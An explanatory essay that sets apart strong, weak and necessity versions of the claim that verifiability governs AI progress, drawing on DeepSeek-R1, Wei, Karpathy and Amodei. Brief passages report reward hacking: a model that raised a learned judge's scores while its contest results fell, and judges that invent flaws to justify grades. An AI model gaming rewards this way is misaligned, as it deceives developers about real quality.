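# Strong, weak and necessity versions of the claim that verifiability governs AI progress

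## What is verification, and why would AI progress depend on it?

Verification means judging whether a proposed answer to a task is correct or good. The *verifier* is whatever does the judging: a computer program, a proof checker, a person, a trained model or an experiment. Verification matters to artificial intelligence (AI) because of how companies now train language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. In an important part of that training, a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers, so a verifier has to decide which answers were good. Many researchers have concluded that AI advances fastest, or only, on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. The second claim is much stronger than the first, and assessing either requires some understanding of what verification contributes to training.

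### Three tasks

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, uses the phrase "asymmetry of verification" for the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. Sudoku is one of his examples. A hard puzzle can take an evening to solve, because the solver has to try many candidate digits against many constraints, but it takes only a minute or two to check that every row, column and box of a finished grid holds the digits 1 to 9 once each. Wei also gives examples of tasks that are as hard to check as to solve, or harder. The sure way to check the sum of two 900-digit numbers is to add them again. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

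The diet lacks an *easy check*, meaning verification that is automatic, takes seconds, works at scale and tracks real quality closely. The Sudoku has one, and so does the long sum, since a computer adds 900-digit numbers in far less than a second. Asymmetry is the ratio between the effort of solving and the effort of checking, but the ease of a check depends on its absolute effort, which matters a great deal for training a model.

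### From imitation to reward

Training a language model starts with *imitation*, in which the model learns to reproduce examples of human work. Developers feed it text and repeatedly adjust it to better predict the next word fragment. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion fragments to train DeepSeek-V3 this way, and released the model in December 2024. A second round of imitation usually follows, on a much smaller set of questions paired with good answers.

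Copying human examples takes a model a long way. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on a reasoning model it built on V3, argues that those examples also cap the model's performance. It adds that people's written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a learner most needs to see.

In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own attempts, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When the score comes from an automatic check, the method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for the last stage of its training recipe, which came after imitation of worked examples and a stage that used comparisons between better and worse answers. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant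 way of turning a pre-trained model into a reasoning model.

In one step, the model might be asked for which positive integer *n* the number *n*⁴ + 289 is a perfect square. One of the worked examples in *DeepSeek-R1* comes down to this equation. The answer key gives 12, since 12⁴ + 289 = 145². The model writes eight separate solutions, with some randomness in the word choice so that they differ. Suppose that two of them end in 12 and the other six do not. A short program compares each final answer with the key and assigns a reward of 1 to the two matches and 0 to the rest.

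DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then scores every attempt relative to its group:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two correct attempts score about +1.73 and the six wrong ones about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes slightly more likely to write the first two and slightly less likely to write the others. It limits the change in two ways. Within one update, shifting an attempt's probability past a set limit brings no further benefit, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from an earlier copy of itself.

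Training gave the model no worked solution and did not check its reasoning, so an attempt that guessed 12 earned the same reward as one that derived it. If all eight attempts had failed, every reward would have equalled the average, and the model would have learned nothing about the problem from that step.

The real run was larger. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that skipped the second round of imitation, trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million checked attempts. The run took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors, or a little over a minute per step for writing, checking and adjusting. During the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

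DeepSeek's system wrote 8,192 attempts at a time, enough for 16 steps, and then drew a fresh batch from the adjusted model. If a two-year dietary trial replaced the answer key, each batch would need 8,192 trials side by side. The next batch could not begin until they had all finished, because its attempts come from a model that the earlier results have changed. The 10,400 steps take 650 batches, which would last 1,300 years at two years each. Wei likewise argues that fast, clean checks let a developer take many gradient steps (single adjustments of the network), each with a lot of signal in it.

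Much shorter delays also hinder training. As of January 2025, DeepSeek had not widely applied large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering tasks because evaluating each attempt took too long. DeepSeek said this was why it had not achieved a huge improvement over V3 on software engineering benchmarks.

### What "verifiable" means

Wei treats verifiability as a matter of five properties:

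- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scalability:** many checks can run at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the result of the check follows the quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
- **Continuous reward:** the check makes it easy to rank many solutions to one problem, where a bare pass or fail would not.

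Most AI benchmarks lack the fifth, he concedes, though averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples yields a graded score all the same.

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, approaches the question from the learner's perspective and asks how far an AI can "practice" a task. Practice requires an environment that is *resettable*, so that the system can start a new attempt; *efficient*, so that it can make many attempts; and *rewardable*, meaning that an automated process can score each one.

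Wei's and Karpathy's lists of conditions overlap but differ in two ways. Wei's has no equivalent of resetting, so it doesn't exclude a live negotiation that ends in a clear result but allows no second try. Objective truth is missing from Karpathy's list, and his examples of verifiable tasks include the amount of time people spend watching videos. A platform can measure that to the second, but people disagree about whether more viewing is a good outcome. Wei and Karpathy each base a claim about AI progress on their conditions.

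Verifiability comes in degrees, so neither list draws a sharp line between verifiable tasks and all others. People can often make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work beforehand. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem that the marker would otherwise have to solve first. Reading a stranger's program for errors is tedious, but a good set of tests will do most of the checking in moments. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. Wei observes that a list of famous players would be useful for checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player" but would still leave work to do.

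Preparing problems for verification can take considerable work. DeepSeek wanted to use 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that do not publish their tests. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company had an older model write programs that generate test inputs. The company then discarded the tests on which known correct solutions gave wrong outputs, and from the rest selected those that known incorrect solutions failed. It left mathematical proofs out of the training data because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

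A check made this way is still a proxy for what people want. A poor check can accept a wrong answer, such as a program that exploits weak tests. It can also reject a correct answer, for instance one in an unexpected format, and the model then learns to avoid something it should have kept. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as domains with automatic checks, but it gives only the first of these errors as a remaining failure.

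### Where no cheap check exists

Plenty of valuable work, such as essays, business strategy and proofs in ordinary prose, has no answer key or tests. Karpathy thinks a model can improve at such work only through generalization ("fingers crossed") or weaker means like imitation. But developers can also build a substitute for the missing check.

A *learned judge* is a model that developers train or prompt to score answers that can't be checked automatically. It is usually trained on large numbers of human preferences between answers, then used in place of the humans during reinforcement learning. The model under training may find answers that score higher without being any better. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this happening in one run, where the judge's scores kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore kept learned judges away from reasoning tasks, and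 used its preference judge only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage.

Later that year, another DeepSeek team used a learned judge on the proofs that the first team had set aside. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade machine-written proofs at 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained a judge to predict the grades. A judge trained this way can earn full marks by giving the right grade and inventing flaws to justify it, so they trained a second model to review the judge's criticisms and added its assessment to the judge's reward. They then used the judge to train a model that writes proofs. With a great deal of computation per problem, that model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, as graded by human experts. This is a strong result for a learned judge, though the training required human grades at the start,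 and experts in mathematics mostly agree on what counts as an error.

A model can improve by judging its own answers only if it judges answers better than it produces them. The size of this advantage is called the *generator–verifier gap*. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured it by sampling 128 answers to each problem, having the same model score them, discarding the low-scoring answers and comparing accuracy before and after. In a hypothetical case where 40% of all the answers are right and 55% of the remaining ones are, the gap is 15 percentage points.

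On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models they tried had no gap under nearly every way of asking for a verdict. Larger models had a gap, but it shrank to zero within a few rounds of self-training. A later study of logic puzzles, *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), found a similar limit. A model with 4 billion parameters taught itself to do better on puzzles with two or three characters, but could not work its way up to those with six to eight without the true answers. Both studies used models far below the current frontier, and Song and colleagues found that the gap, measured relative to the room left for improvement, grew with the computation used in pre-training. Shao and colleagues tried to keep the gap open by using more computation for judging. Their system criticised each new proof many times, reviewed the criticisms, and used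 the verdicts to retrain the judge. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human grading entirely.

*Transfer* is improvement at one task that results from training on others. If practice on checkable tasks made a model better at everything else, it would hardly matter that some tasks can't be checked. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested for transfer by training copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. Training on competition mathematics with an answer key raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training set contained almost no programming. It also improved open-ended conversation, but less than training on chat prompts did. On AlpacaEval 2, where another language model compares answers to everyday requests, the mathematics-trained copy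 went from 4.3% to 29.9%, while a copy trained on chat prompts with a learned judge reached 61.2%.

The copy trained on chat, without an answer key, also did about as well on a standard mathematics test as the copy trained on mathematics (79.2% against 79.8%). Yin and colleagues suggest that a good preference judge may already encode something about correctness. Because a language model both supplied the rewards for the chat training and graded the conversations, they repeated part of the grading with a different model. All the scores dropped, but their order stayed the same. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and gave answers of modest length to single questions. The experiment therefore concerns abilities that a little training can draw out of a small model, and doesn't show how far transfer extends to long tasks or tasks near the limits of human skill.

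## What do the strong, weak and necessity versions each claim?

The idea that AI progress depends on verification covers at least three claims. The *strong version* is that AI will solve any solvable task that has an easy check, like the check on a finished Sudoku. The *weak version* is that, other things equal, AI improves faster at tasks that are easier to check. The *necessity version* is that AI cannot become superhuman at a task, meaning better than the best human experts, without a check on it.

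AI successes in mathematics and programming fit all three claims. Telling the claims apart requires looking at tasks where AI fails even though its answers are easy to check, or succeeds even though they are not easy to check.

### Exact statements

Each claim needs a task, a check, a performance bar and a time:

- *Strong version.* If a task is solvable and has a cheap check, some AI system will reach the bar on it by a stated date.
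- *Weak version.* If two tasks differ only in that one is easier to check, AI performance will tend to rise faster on that one.
- *Necessity version.* If an AI system is superhuman at a task on some date, a check on that task was available before then.

The comparison is simplest if the bar in the strong version is superhuman performance too, and if the check in the necessity version is a cheap one. (For a game like noughts and crosses, which people already play perfectly, matching them has to count as solving it.) Write C for "the task has a cheap check" and S for "AI is superhuman at the task". Leaving dates aside, the claims become:

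- strong: C → S
- necessity: S → C
- weak: P(S | C) > P(S | not C), other things equal

The strong version says that easy verification is sufficient for success, and the necessity version says that it is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary conditions for human life, but a planet could have both without having any people. Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, describes "is necessary for" and "is sufficient for" as converse relations. Here, the strong version says that if verification is easy, AI will succeed, and the necessity version says that if AI succeeds, verification was easy. Neither claim implies the other.

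According to the strong version, AI will eventually solve every task that is easy to check. According to the necessity version, AI cannot be superhuman at a task that has no check. The weak version allows exceptions to both claims, because it only compares rates of progress.

### An example with 40 tasks

In a hypothetical set of 40 tasks, 20 are easy to check and 20 are not. After some years, AI is superhuman at 15 of the easy-to-check tasks and 3 of the others.

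The results fit the weak version well, with success rates of 75% on the checkable tasks and 15% on the others. If checks made no difference and the 18 successes fell at random among the 40 tasks, a split at least this favourable to the checkable tasks would occur about once in 6,000 tries.

Besides chance, a difference between computer tasks and physical ones could also explain the gap. Suppose that 16 of the checkable tasks and only 4 of the uncheckable ones take place entirely on a computer, that the rest involve physical work, and that all 18 successes are on computer tasks. AI has then mastered 15 of the 16 checkable computer tasks, 3 of the 4 uncheckable ones, and no physical tasks. Most of the gap came from the difference between computer and physical work, and one more success would have put the uncheckable computer tasks ahead. "Other things equal" therefore has to cover whether a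 task is done on a computer, as well as how much training data it has and how much money developers spend on it.

The 3 successes without easy checks contradict the necessity version, at least in the narrow form used so far, and one would have been enough. A defender can argue that the tasks had easy checks after all, or that AI isn't superhuman at them. Arguing that exceptions are rare doesn't help, because the "cannot" in the necessity version rules out any exception.

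The 5 unsolved tasks that are easy to check contradict the strong version only if it sets a deadline that has passed. Without a deadline, a defender can always say that AI will solve them later. Wei gives a rough deadline in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, where he expects AI to solve solvable problems with all five of his properties "in the next few years".

The word "solvable" also gives defenders of the claim a way to explain away AI's failures. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that a task can be fully verifiable and still computationally intractable, meaning that a correct answer exists but finding it may take more computation than anyone will ever have. If defenders decide that a task was unsolvable only after AI has failed at it, the claim can't be tested, so they have to list the solvable tasks beforehand.

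Other results for the same 40 tasks show that one version can be true while another is false. In each row, the deadline has passed and the two groups are alike in every other respect.

| Superhuman, cheap check | Superhuman, no cheap check | Strong | Necessity | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | holds | holds | supported |
| 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | holds | fails | not supported |
| 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 | fails | holds | supported |
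| 15 of 20 | 3 of 20 | fails | fails | supported |
| 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | fails | fails | not supported |

Either the strong version or the necessity version can be true while the other is false. The strong version also doesn't imply the weak one, because if AI masters every task at the same pace, being easy to check is sufficient for mastery but makes no difference to the pace. Once AI reaches superhuman performance on one task, the necessity version does imply a gap between verifiable and unverifiable tasks, but it implies nothing about how fast AI improves below that level.

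### Who checks?

All these verdicts depend on agreement about which tasks have a check, which requires first settling who or what may do the checking. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, lists people, programs, oracles, communities and superintelligences as possible verifiers of mathematical proofs. For AI training, the main candidates are programs, people, learned judges and nature, where the outcome of an experiment settles the matter.

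A wider definition of "check" makes the necessity version easier to defend but the strong version harder. Suppose that human experts can reliably judge 12 of the 20 tasks without easy checks, including the 3 that AI has mastered. If their judgement counts as a check, 32 tasks now have one. AI has mastered 18 of those and none of the remaining 8, so there are no longer any counterexamples to necessity. But a defender of the strong version who accepts the same definition must now explain 14 unsolved tasks instead of 5.

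Learned judges are hard to classify. They run automatically and in seconds, like a program, but their scores may not track quality. DeepSeek found this when its judge's scores rose while the model's contest results fell. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* contains a proof that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate on a task where people disagree about the right answer. The standard for a quick, automatic check therefore has to allow some error, and whoever sorts the tasks has to choose how much.

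The claim can also be stricter about who does the checking. In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argues that an AI system can build up and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. He thought systems that rely on people to find their errors would stay limited to what people can monitor and understand. On his principle, grades from human experts are not the right kind of check, however accurate they are. If AI became superhuman at a task through such grades and still couldn't assess its own work, that would count against Sutton's principle but not against a version that accepts human verifiers.

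### When does the check happen?

A check can score attempts during training, guide the search for an answer, or come after deployment. A task may have a check at one stage but not at another. In competition mathematics, for example, developers have the answer key during training, but a model facing a new problem does not. *Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog post about these distinctions, argues that without the key, checking an answer is almost as hard as finding it.

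Sutton's example of checking during search is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which tested each possible move by searching through the positions that could follow. People had tuned the formula that scored those positions, and Deep Blue had no way to assess it. Deep Blue could therefore "verify itself" only in the sense of checking its moves.

The necessity version requires a check that comes before the performance and that the system or its training uses. A check that arrives after deployment is too late to have shaped the system that gave the answer, though it may help to train the next one. To show that AI is superhuman at a task, someone must have compared its work with that of the best experts. If that comparison could count as the required check, no counterexample to the necessity version would be possible.

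A task that lacks an easy check can also gain one later. *Veritas* (2026) presents a system that generates verifiers without a reference answer for agent tasks, in which a model acts through software tools. The prompt instructs a model to work out from the task description what success would look like, then to test only observable results. According to the prompt, testing for one particular implementation would reject correct answers that are "written differently". If a generated verifier is accurate, the task now has an easy check that it lacked before. A fair test of the strong version would measure progress on that task from when the check appeared.

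### Which bar?

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes levels of performance that compare AI with adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of those adults, "expert" at least the 90th, "exceptional" at least the 99th, and "superhuman" better than all humans.

Suppose the bar is competence, and AI has reached it on all 40 of the invented tasks. The strong version then holds, since AI has reached the bar on all 20 tasks that are easy to check. The necessity version would fail, because the other 20 tasks are all counterexamples. The weak version would need the dates on which AI became competent at each task, since the final count is the same in both groups. A lower bar therefore makes the strong version easier to satisfy and the necessity version harder. This is why it makes sense for necessity claims to concern superhuman performance.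 Imitation may well bring a model to ordinary human skill, and DeepSeek argued that human examples cap performance, not that they are useless.

The meaning of "superhuman" is still open to dispute. Morris and colleagues rate Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as exceptional, and reserve the superhuman level for systems such as AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. They leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. A system may also perform worse in use than it could in principle. Morris and colleagues estimate that DALL-E 2, an image generator, reached the expert level but may have been only competent in practice, because most people found it too hard to write good prompts.

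A badly chosen bar can also make necessity true by definition. *Closing the Loop* (2026), an article on legal AI, argues that current systems cannot reach "legal superintelligence" because their reasoning is neither auditable nor trustworthy. It proposes that a formal verifier accept or reject each step of an analysis. Courts may well have good reasons to want that. But if legal work must come with a certificate of correctness to count as superhuman, it requires a verifier by definition. Senior judges could help test whether an AI without a verifier can write better legal opinions than any lawyer by comparing the opinions blind.

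### The task itself or related tasks?

*Rethinking Verifiability* separates two situations that people often lump together. In one, solutions to the actual problem being solved can be checked. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly modifies candidate solutions and keeps those that score well, is designed for this case. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of side 1. The system needs to succeed only on that problem, so it doesn't matter whether what it finds helps with others.

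In the other situation, developers have checks for a set of related problems and want the model to handle new ones. This is how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards normally works. If every problem needed its own check, any model that solved new competition problems without an answer key would help refute the necessity version, and that seems too easy a way to refute it. It makes more sense to treat a task as a kind of problem, and to say that competition mathematics is easy to check because developers can collect problems with known answers.

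How broad a kind of task can be is less clear. Yin and colleagues found that training a small model on mathematics improved its programming, so a check on one task can help with another. But if any helpful check counts, the necessity version rules out nothing that a language model might achieve. Language models learn to predict the next word fragment, which can be checked automatically against the fragment that actually came next, and almost everything they do draws on that training.

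In the 40-task example, one of the 3 successes without an easy check might be closely related to a checkable task, as writing proofs in ordinary prose is to solving problems with numerical answers. If a check on the related task counts, 2 counterexamples remain.

### Narrow and broad necessity

Different answers to these questions yield many possible necessity claims. Two of them mark out most of the range:

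- *Narrow necessity.* No AI system becomes superhuman at a kind of task unless its training, or its search for answers, uses an automatic cheap check on that kind of task.
- *Broad necessity.* No AI system becomes superhuman at a kind of task unless its training, or its search for answers, uses some signal that correlates with quality. The signal may come from any source, including people, learned judges and experiments, and may score attempts at the task itself or at close relatives.

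An easy check is one such signal, so if narrow necessity is true, broad necessity is also true. The reverse doesn't follow. The 3 successes without easy checks refute narrow necessity, but they don't refute broad necessity if human experts graded the system's attempts at all 3 tasks during training.

Broad necessity requires very little, because even a poor signal can be useful when many judgements are combined. If a judge picks the better of two answers 51% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 10,000 judgements picks the better answer about 98% of the time. But repetition doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time it sees a given pair. Whether the errors cancel out can therefore matter more than how strongly the signal correlates with the right answer.

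Broad necessity rules something out only if it requires a signal that scores the system's own attempts. A system that became superhuman at a task purely by imitating human work would then be a counterexample. Without that requirement, a defender could reply that imitating published writing already uses a signal about quality, because published writing is better than average.

### What would count against each version?

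| Version | Contradicted by | Not contradicted by |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, with a deadline | One solvable task with a cheap check that AI has not mastered by the date | AI failing at tasks without cheap checks |
| Strong, no deadline | A demonstration that AI can never master some solvable task with a cheap check | Any number of tasks that AI has not mastered yet |
| Weak | Well-matched groups of tasks in which AI improves no faster where checking is easier | A few exceptions in either direction |
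| Narrow necessity | One kind of task at which AI became superhuman without an automatic cheap check | AI failing at tasks that have cheap checks |
| Broad necessity | One kind of task at which AI became superhuman although nothing had scored its attempts at that task or close relatives | Superhuman performance that came from human ratings or slow experiments |

Some of these observations are much easier to make than others. When AI fails at a task that is easy to check, the check reveals the failure. Evidence against necessity has to come from tasks that are hard to check, where testing a claim of superhuman performance may require a panel of experts or a long trial. Standard benchmarks offer little help because, according to Wei, virtually all popular ones from the past ten years have fast, objective checks.

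Slower progress can go unnoticed for the same reason. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* discusses tasks for which good evaluations are hard to build, such as designing an experiment or proposing a research idea. Its author imagines that most researchers therefore rely on their daily experience with the models. A researcher who needs ideas worth 7 out of 10 will reject those from successive models that score 2, 4 and 6, and may feel that nothing has changed.

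When evaluators miss superhuman performance on tasks that are hard to check, the weak version looks better supported than it is, and counterexamples to the necessity version go unnoticed. Suppose AI were superhuman at 75% of the tasks that are easy to check and at 8 of the 20 that are not, but evaluators had shown it for only 3 of those 8. The measured gap between the two groups would be 60 percentage points, while the true gap would be 35.

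## Which version does each published statement make?

Writers on verification and AI progress rarely make only one version of the claim. Jason Wei states the weak and strong versions in consecutive sentences, and Andrej Karpathy's essay on the subject also contains both. Rich Sutton has twice made a necessity claim, but neither was about easy checks. Words such as "can", "only" and "usually" often determine which version a sentence expresses and what would count as a counterexample.

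### Is an easy check enough?

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* states the strong version most plainly. In it, Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". He gives no deadline for this prediction, which is half of what he calls "verifier's law".

His forecast for "the next few years" covers fewer tasks, because it requires all five of his properties, including a score that ranks different solutions to the same problem. For example, a computer can check a proof of an open conjecture line by line if the proof is written in a suitable form. The check is fast, objective and almost free of error, so the conjecture falls under the law if it has a proof. But the computer only accepts or rejects a proof and doesn't rank the failures. On a strict reading, the forecast therefore excludes this conjecture and would not be wrong if the conjecture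 were still open in 2035.

It is also unclear what counts as solving a problem. In Wei's hexagon problem, "solved" could mean beating the best known arrangement of the 11 small hexagons or finding the best possible one. A program can confirm the first by checking that the small hexagons fit and measuring the outer one. Confirming the second generally takes a proof, because the program can't tell from an arrangement whether a smaller outer hexagon is possible.

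The essay's wording changed from "law" to "rule". *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* appeared in July 2025, and a translator republished it under that title the same month. A year later, in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* ("AI will do anything that is easy to verify"), the Chinese-language blogger NOTA6 (2026) reproduced a text with "rule" in place of "law" and an extra passage on P = NP.

P = NP is the unsolved computer science question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In an added passage, Wei distinguishes his rule from that question by saying that the rule doesn't cover how long AI would take to solve a problem. In context he means computing time, but he also gives no date by which AI would solve it. In the same passage, he extends the rule to physical tasks. AI would "eventually" find the best catalyst for a chemical reaction,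 or the car shape with the fastest quarter-mile time, provided that people first build systems that measure the results quickly and at scale. If AI fails to find the catalyst, a defender of the rule can therefore attribute the failure to the lack of such a system.

Karpathy's version in *Verifiability* (November 2025) is close to the strong one. He writes that if a task is verifiable, "a neural net can be trained to work extremely well". "Can" is weaker than Wei's "will", since a developer may be able to train a network for a task but never do it. "Extremely well" is also a lower bar than superhuman performance, and Karpathy says only that verifiable tasks may "possibly" advance beyond the top experts.

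In another respect Karpathy claims more than Wei, because he makes no exception for unsolvable tasks. For example, predicting a fair coin toss meets all of his conditions for practice, since a machine can toss the coin repeatedly and score each guess immediately. But no network will be right more than half the time in the long run. Karpathy's claim is plausible only if it is limited, as Wei's is, to tasks that are "possible to solve".

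Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, attached dates to a similar claim in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said he was "very confident on tasks that can be verified" and expected AI to do coding from end to end within one or two years, barring outside shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed chip factories. He saw "no way" that it would fail to do so within ten years.

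This is the strong version applied to one kind of task, with a deadline, and it can turn out wrong by February 2028. Testing it requires care about what counts as success. Amodei distinguished a model that writes 90% of the lines of code, which he said had already happened at Anthropic, from one that does 90% or all of an engineer's tasks, including setting up computer clusters, testing features and writing memos. He called the share of lines "a very weak criterion".

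Patel objected that some of a software engineer's work, such as writing a long memo about where a project should go, is hard to check. Amodei replied that such memos are part of the company's work rather than software engineering, but granted that engineers do write design documents. A test suite can't measure how good a design document is. His coding forecast therefore depends on models becoming good at some work that is hard to verify.

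A different kind of sufficiency claim is that one check might be enough to produce many abilities. David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Sutton mention an argument of this kind in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a chapter about training AI through its own experience. The argument is that maximising a single reward might be enough to produce broadly capable intelligence, because achieving even a simple goal in a complicated world, such as earning a profit, can require many skills.

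Wei and Karpathy make their claims task by task, whereas Silver and Sutton's argument is about general ability and could be right even if some easily checked tasks stayed unsolved. Silver and Sutton state it cautiously ("may be sufficient"). They also report that earlier systems, trained in simulators with clear rewards, mastered many games but did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world. In their view, a precise reward was not enough for general ability in a closed environment.

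### How much does easier checking help?

In the other half of his law, Wei makes a weak claim: the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He gives no unit for either quantity and no weights for his five properties, so he can hardly mean that making a task twice as verifiable makes training twice as easy. Strict proportionality would have another odd consequence. If

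ease of training = constant × verifiability

then a task with zero verifiability has zero ease, and nobody could train AI to do it at all. The weak claim would become a necessity claim. Wei's conclusion is milder than that. He expects AI to be "much smarter at verifiable tasks" and doesn't predict that it will make no progress on the others, so "increases with" is a fairer reading than "is proportional to".

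Ease of training is also different from progress. If nobody is working on a task, AI may improve at it slowly even though it is easy to train on. Karpathy's *Verifiability* is about progress, and it calls verifiability the "most predictive feature" of a task for forecasting what AI will automate. He compares this with forecasting automation around 1980, when the best predictor was whether someone could write down a job's rules. Computers took over typing and bookkeeping, whose rules could be written down.

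Karpathy's "most predictive" is a stronger claim than the weak version. Verifiability could help whenever two tasks are otherwise equal and still matter less than another feature, such as the amount of training data. Karpathy ranks it above all other features, across tasks that differ in many ways at once. This is still a claim about tendencies, so a few exceptions would not refute it.

Five months later, in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) explained some exceptions. Language models could reorganise a program of 100,000 lines, but for a long time they miscounted the letters in "strawberry", even though counting letters is very easy to check. He attributed this unevenness to two factors, which he called "verifiable" and "labs care". AI companies build training environments for tasks they expect to be valuable, especially programming, and leave out many others that are easy to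 check.

The page with these remarks has an unusual origin. After speaking at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia in April 2026, Karpathy gave a language model the transcript along with his recent posts. He then published the model's summary of the talk and its cleaned-up transcript, and labelled both as AI-generated. The summary contains what it calls a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

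In the transcript, Karpathy speaks only of "some combination" of a task being verifiable and labs caring about it. He chose to publish the formula, but his spoken words are better evidence of what he thinks, and they don't commit him to multiplying the two factors.

Because the factors are multiplied, a task that is easy to check can still have a small spike. Suppose that each factor runs from 0 to 1, and that two tasks both score 0.9 for verifiability and 0.8 for data coverage. The first scores 0.9 for both training attention and economic value, so its spike is about 0.58. The second scores 0.1 for training attention and 0.2 for economic value, so its spike is about 0.014, roughly 40 times smaller. If training attention were zero, there would be no spike, however good the check. If the factors were added instead, a very good check could make up for some lack of attention.

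Karpathy's account of the role of money also fits the formula badly. In a post about the talk, Karpathy (2026) writes that revenue and market size determine what the leading laboratories include in their reinforcement learning. On this account, economic value works mainly by attracting training attention, so multiplying the two counts the same influence twice. He adds that he is "still not 100% satisfied" with the explanation, so it makes sense to treat it as provisional.

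One of Karpathy's examples shows how easily an observer could credit verifiability for progress that had another cause. Chess is easy to check, and OpenAI's models became much better at it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Karpathy attributes much of the gain to a decision at OpenAI to add a large amount of chess data to the pre-training text. If he is right, the models learned by imitation, and the ease of checking had little to do with the improvement. In a table of tasks and scores, chess would still appear as a verifiable task on which AI improved quickly.

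Karpathy finds that code written by AI usually works but is often bloated, repetitive and brittle. He repeatedly asked a model to simplify microGPT, his minimal program for training a language model, and it couldn't. He suspects that training doesn't reward elegant code, or doesn't reward it well, whereas tests can show whether code runs. Comparing whether code works with how elegant it is comes closer to the weak version's "other things equal" than comparing programming with poetry, because the same model wrote the code and had the same examples to learn from. But this is one programmer's impression, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to fixing the problem.

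He tells company founders that someone with a verifiable task can build an environment for it, train a model further and get good results, even if the large laboratories show no interest. On this reading, an easy check makes success possible, but someone still has to do the work and pay for it. That agrees with the "can" in his earlier essay, but it counts against Wei's "will" unless every task with an easy check eventually attracts someone willing to pay.

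When the interviewer asked which professions AI would find harder to automate, Karpathy answered that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent". For writing, he imagined a council of language model judges producing "something reasonable". If nearly every task is verifiable to some degree, the claim depends on how hard tasks are to check rather than on whether they can be checked at all. By April 2026 he was therefore defending the weak version, with the priorities of laboratories as a second cause.

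Amodei's forecasts imply a very mild form of the weak version, at least in the long run. He gave 90% odds that within ten years AI would amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to shocks such as war and half to doubts about tasks that aren't verifiable, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. That works out to odds of roughly 95% for verifiable tasks and 90% for the full range, a gap of five percentage points. He may expect a larger gap in the meantime, since he gave a date of one or two years only for coding.

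### Is a check necessary?

Karpathy and Amodei both expect models to do useful work on tasks that have no check. Karpathy doesn't say whether generalisation or imitation could take a model past the best human experts, and his remark about passing them is only about verifiable tasks. So his essay leaves the necessity version open, though it contradicts the cruder idea that a model can learn nothing without a check.

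Amodei said that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". Patel took the emphasis on verification as a sign that Amodei doubted models generalise at all, since people become good at both kinds of task. Amodei answered that generalisation was the reason he was almost sure. In the bad case he described, AI does all the verifiable tasks and many of its skills carry over to other tasks, but not enough to cover them all.

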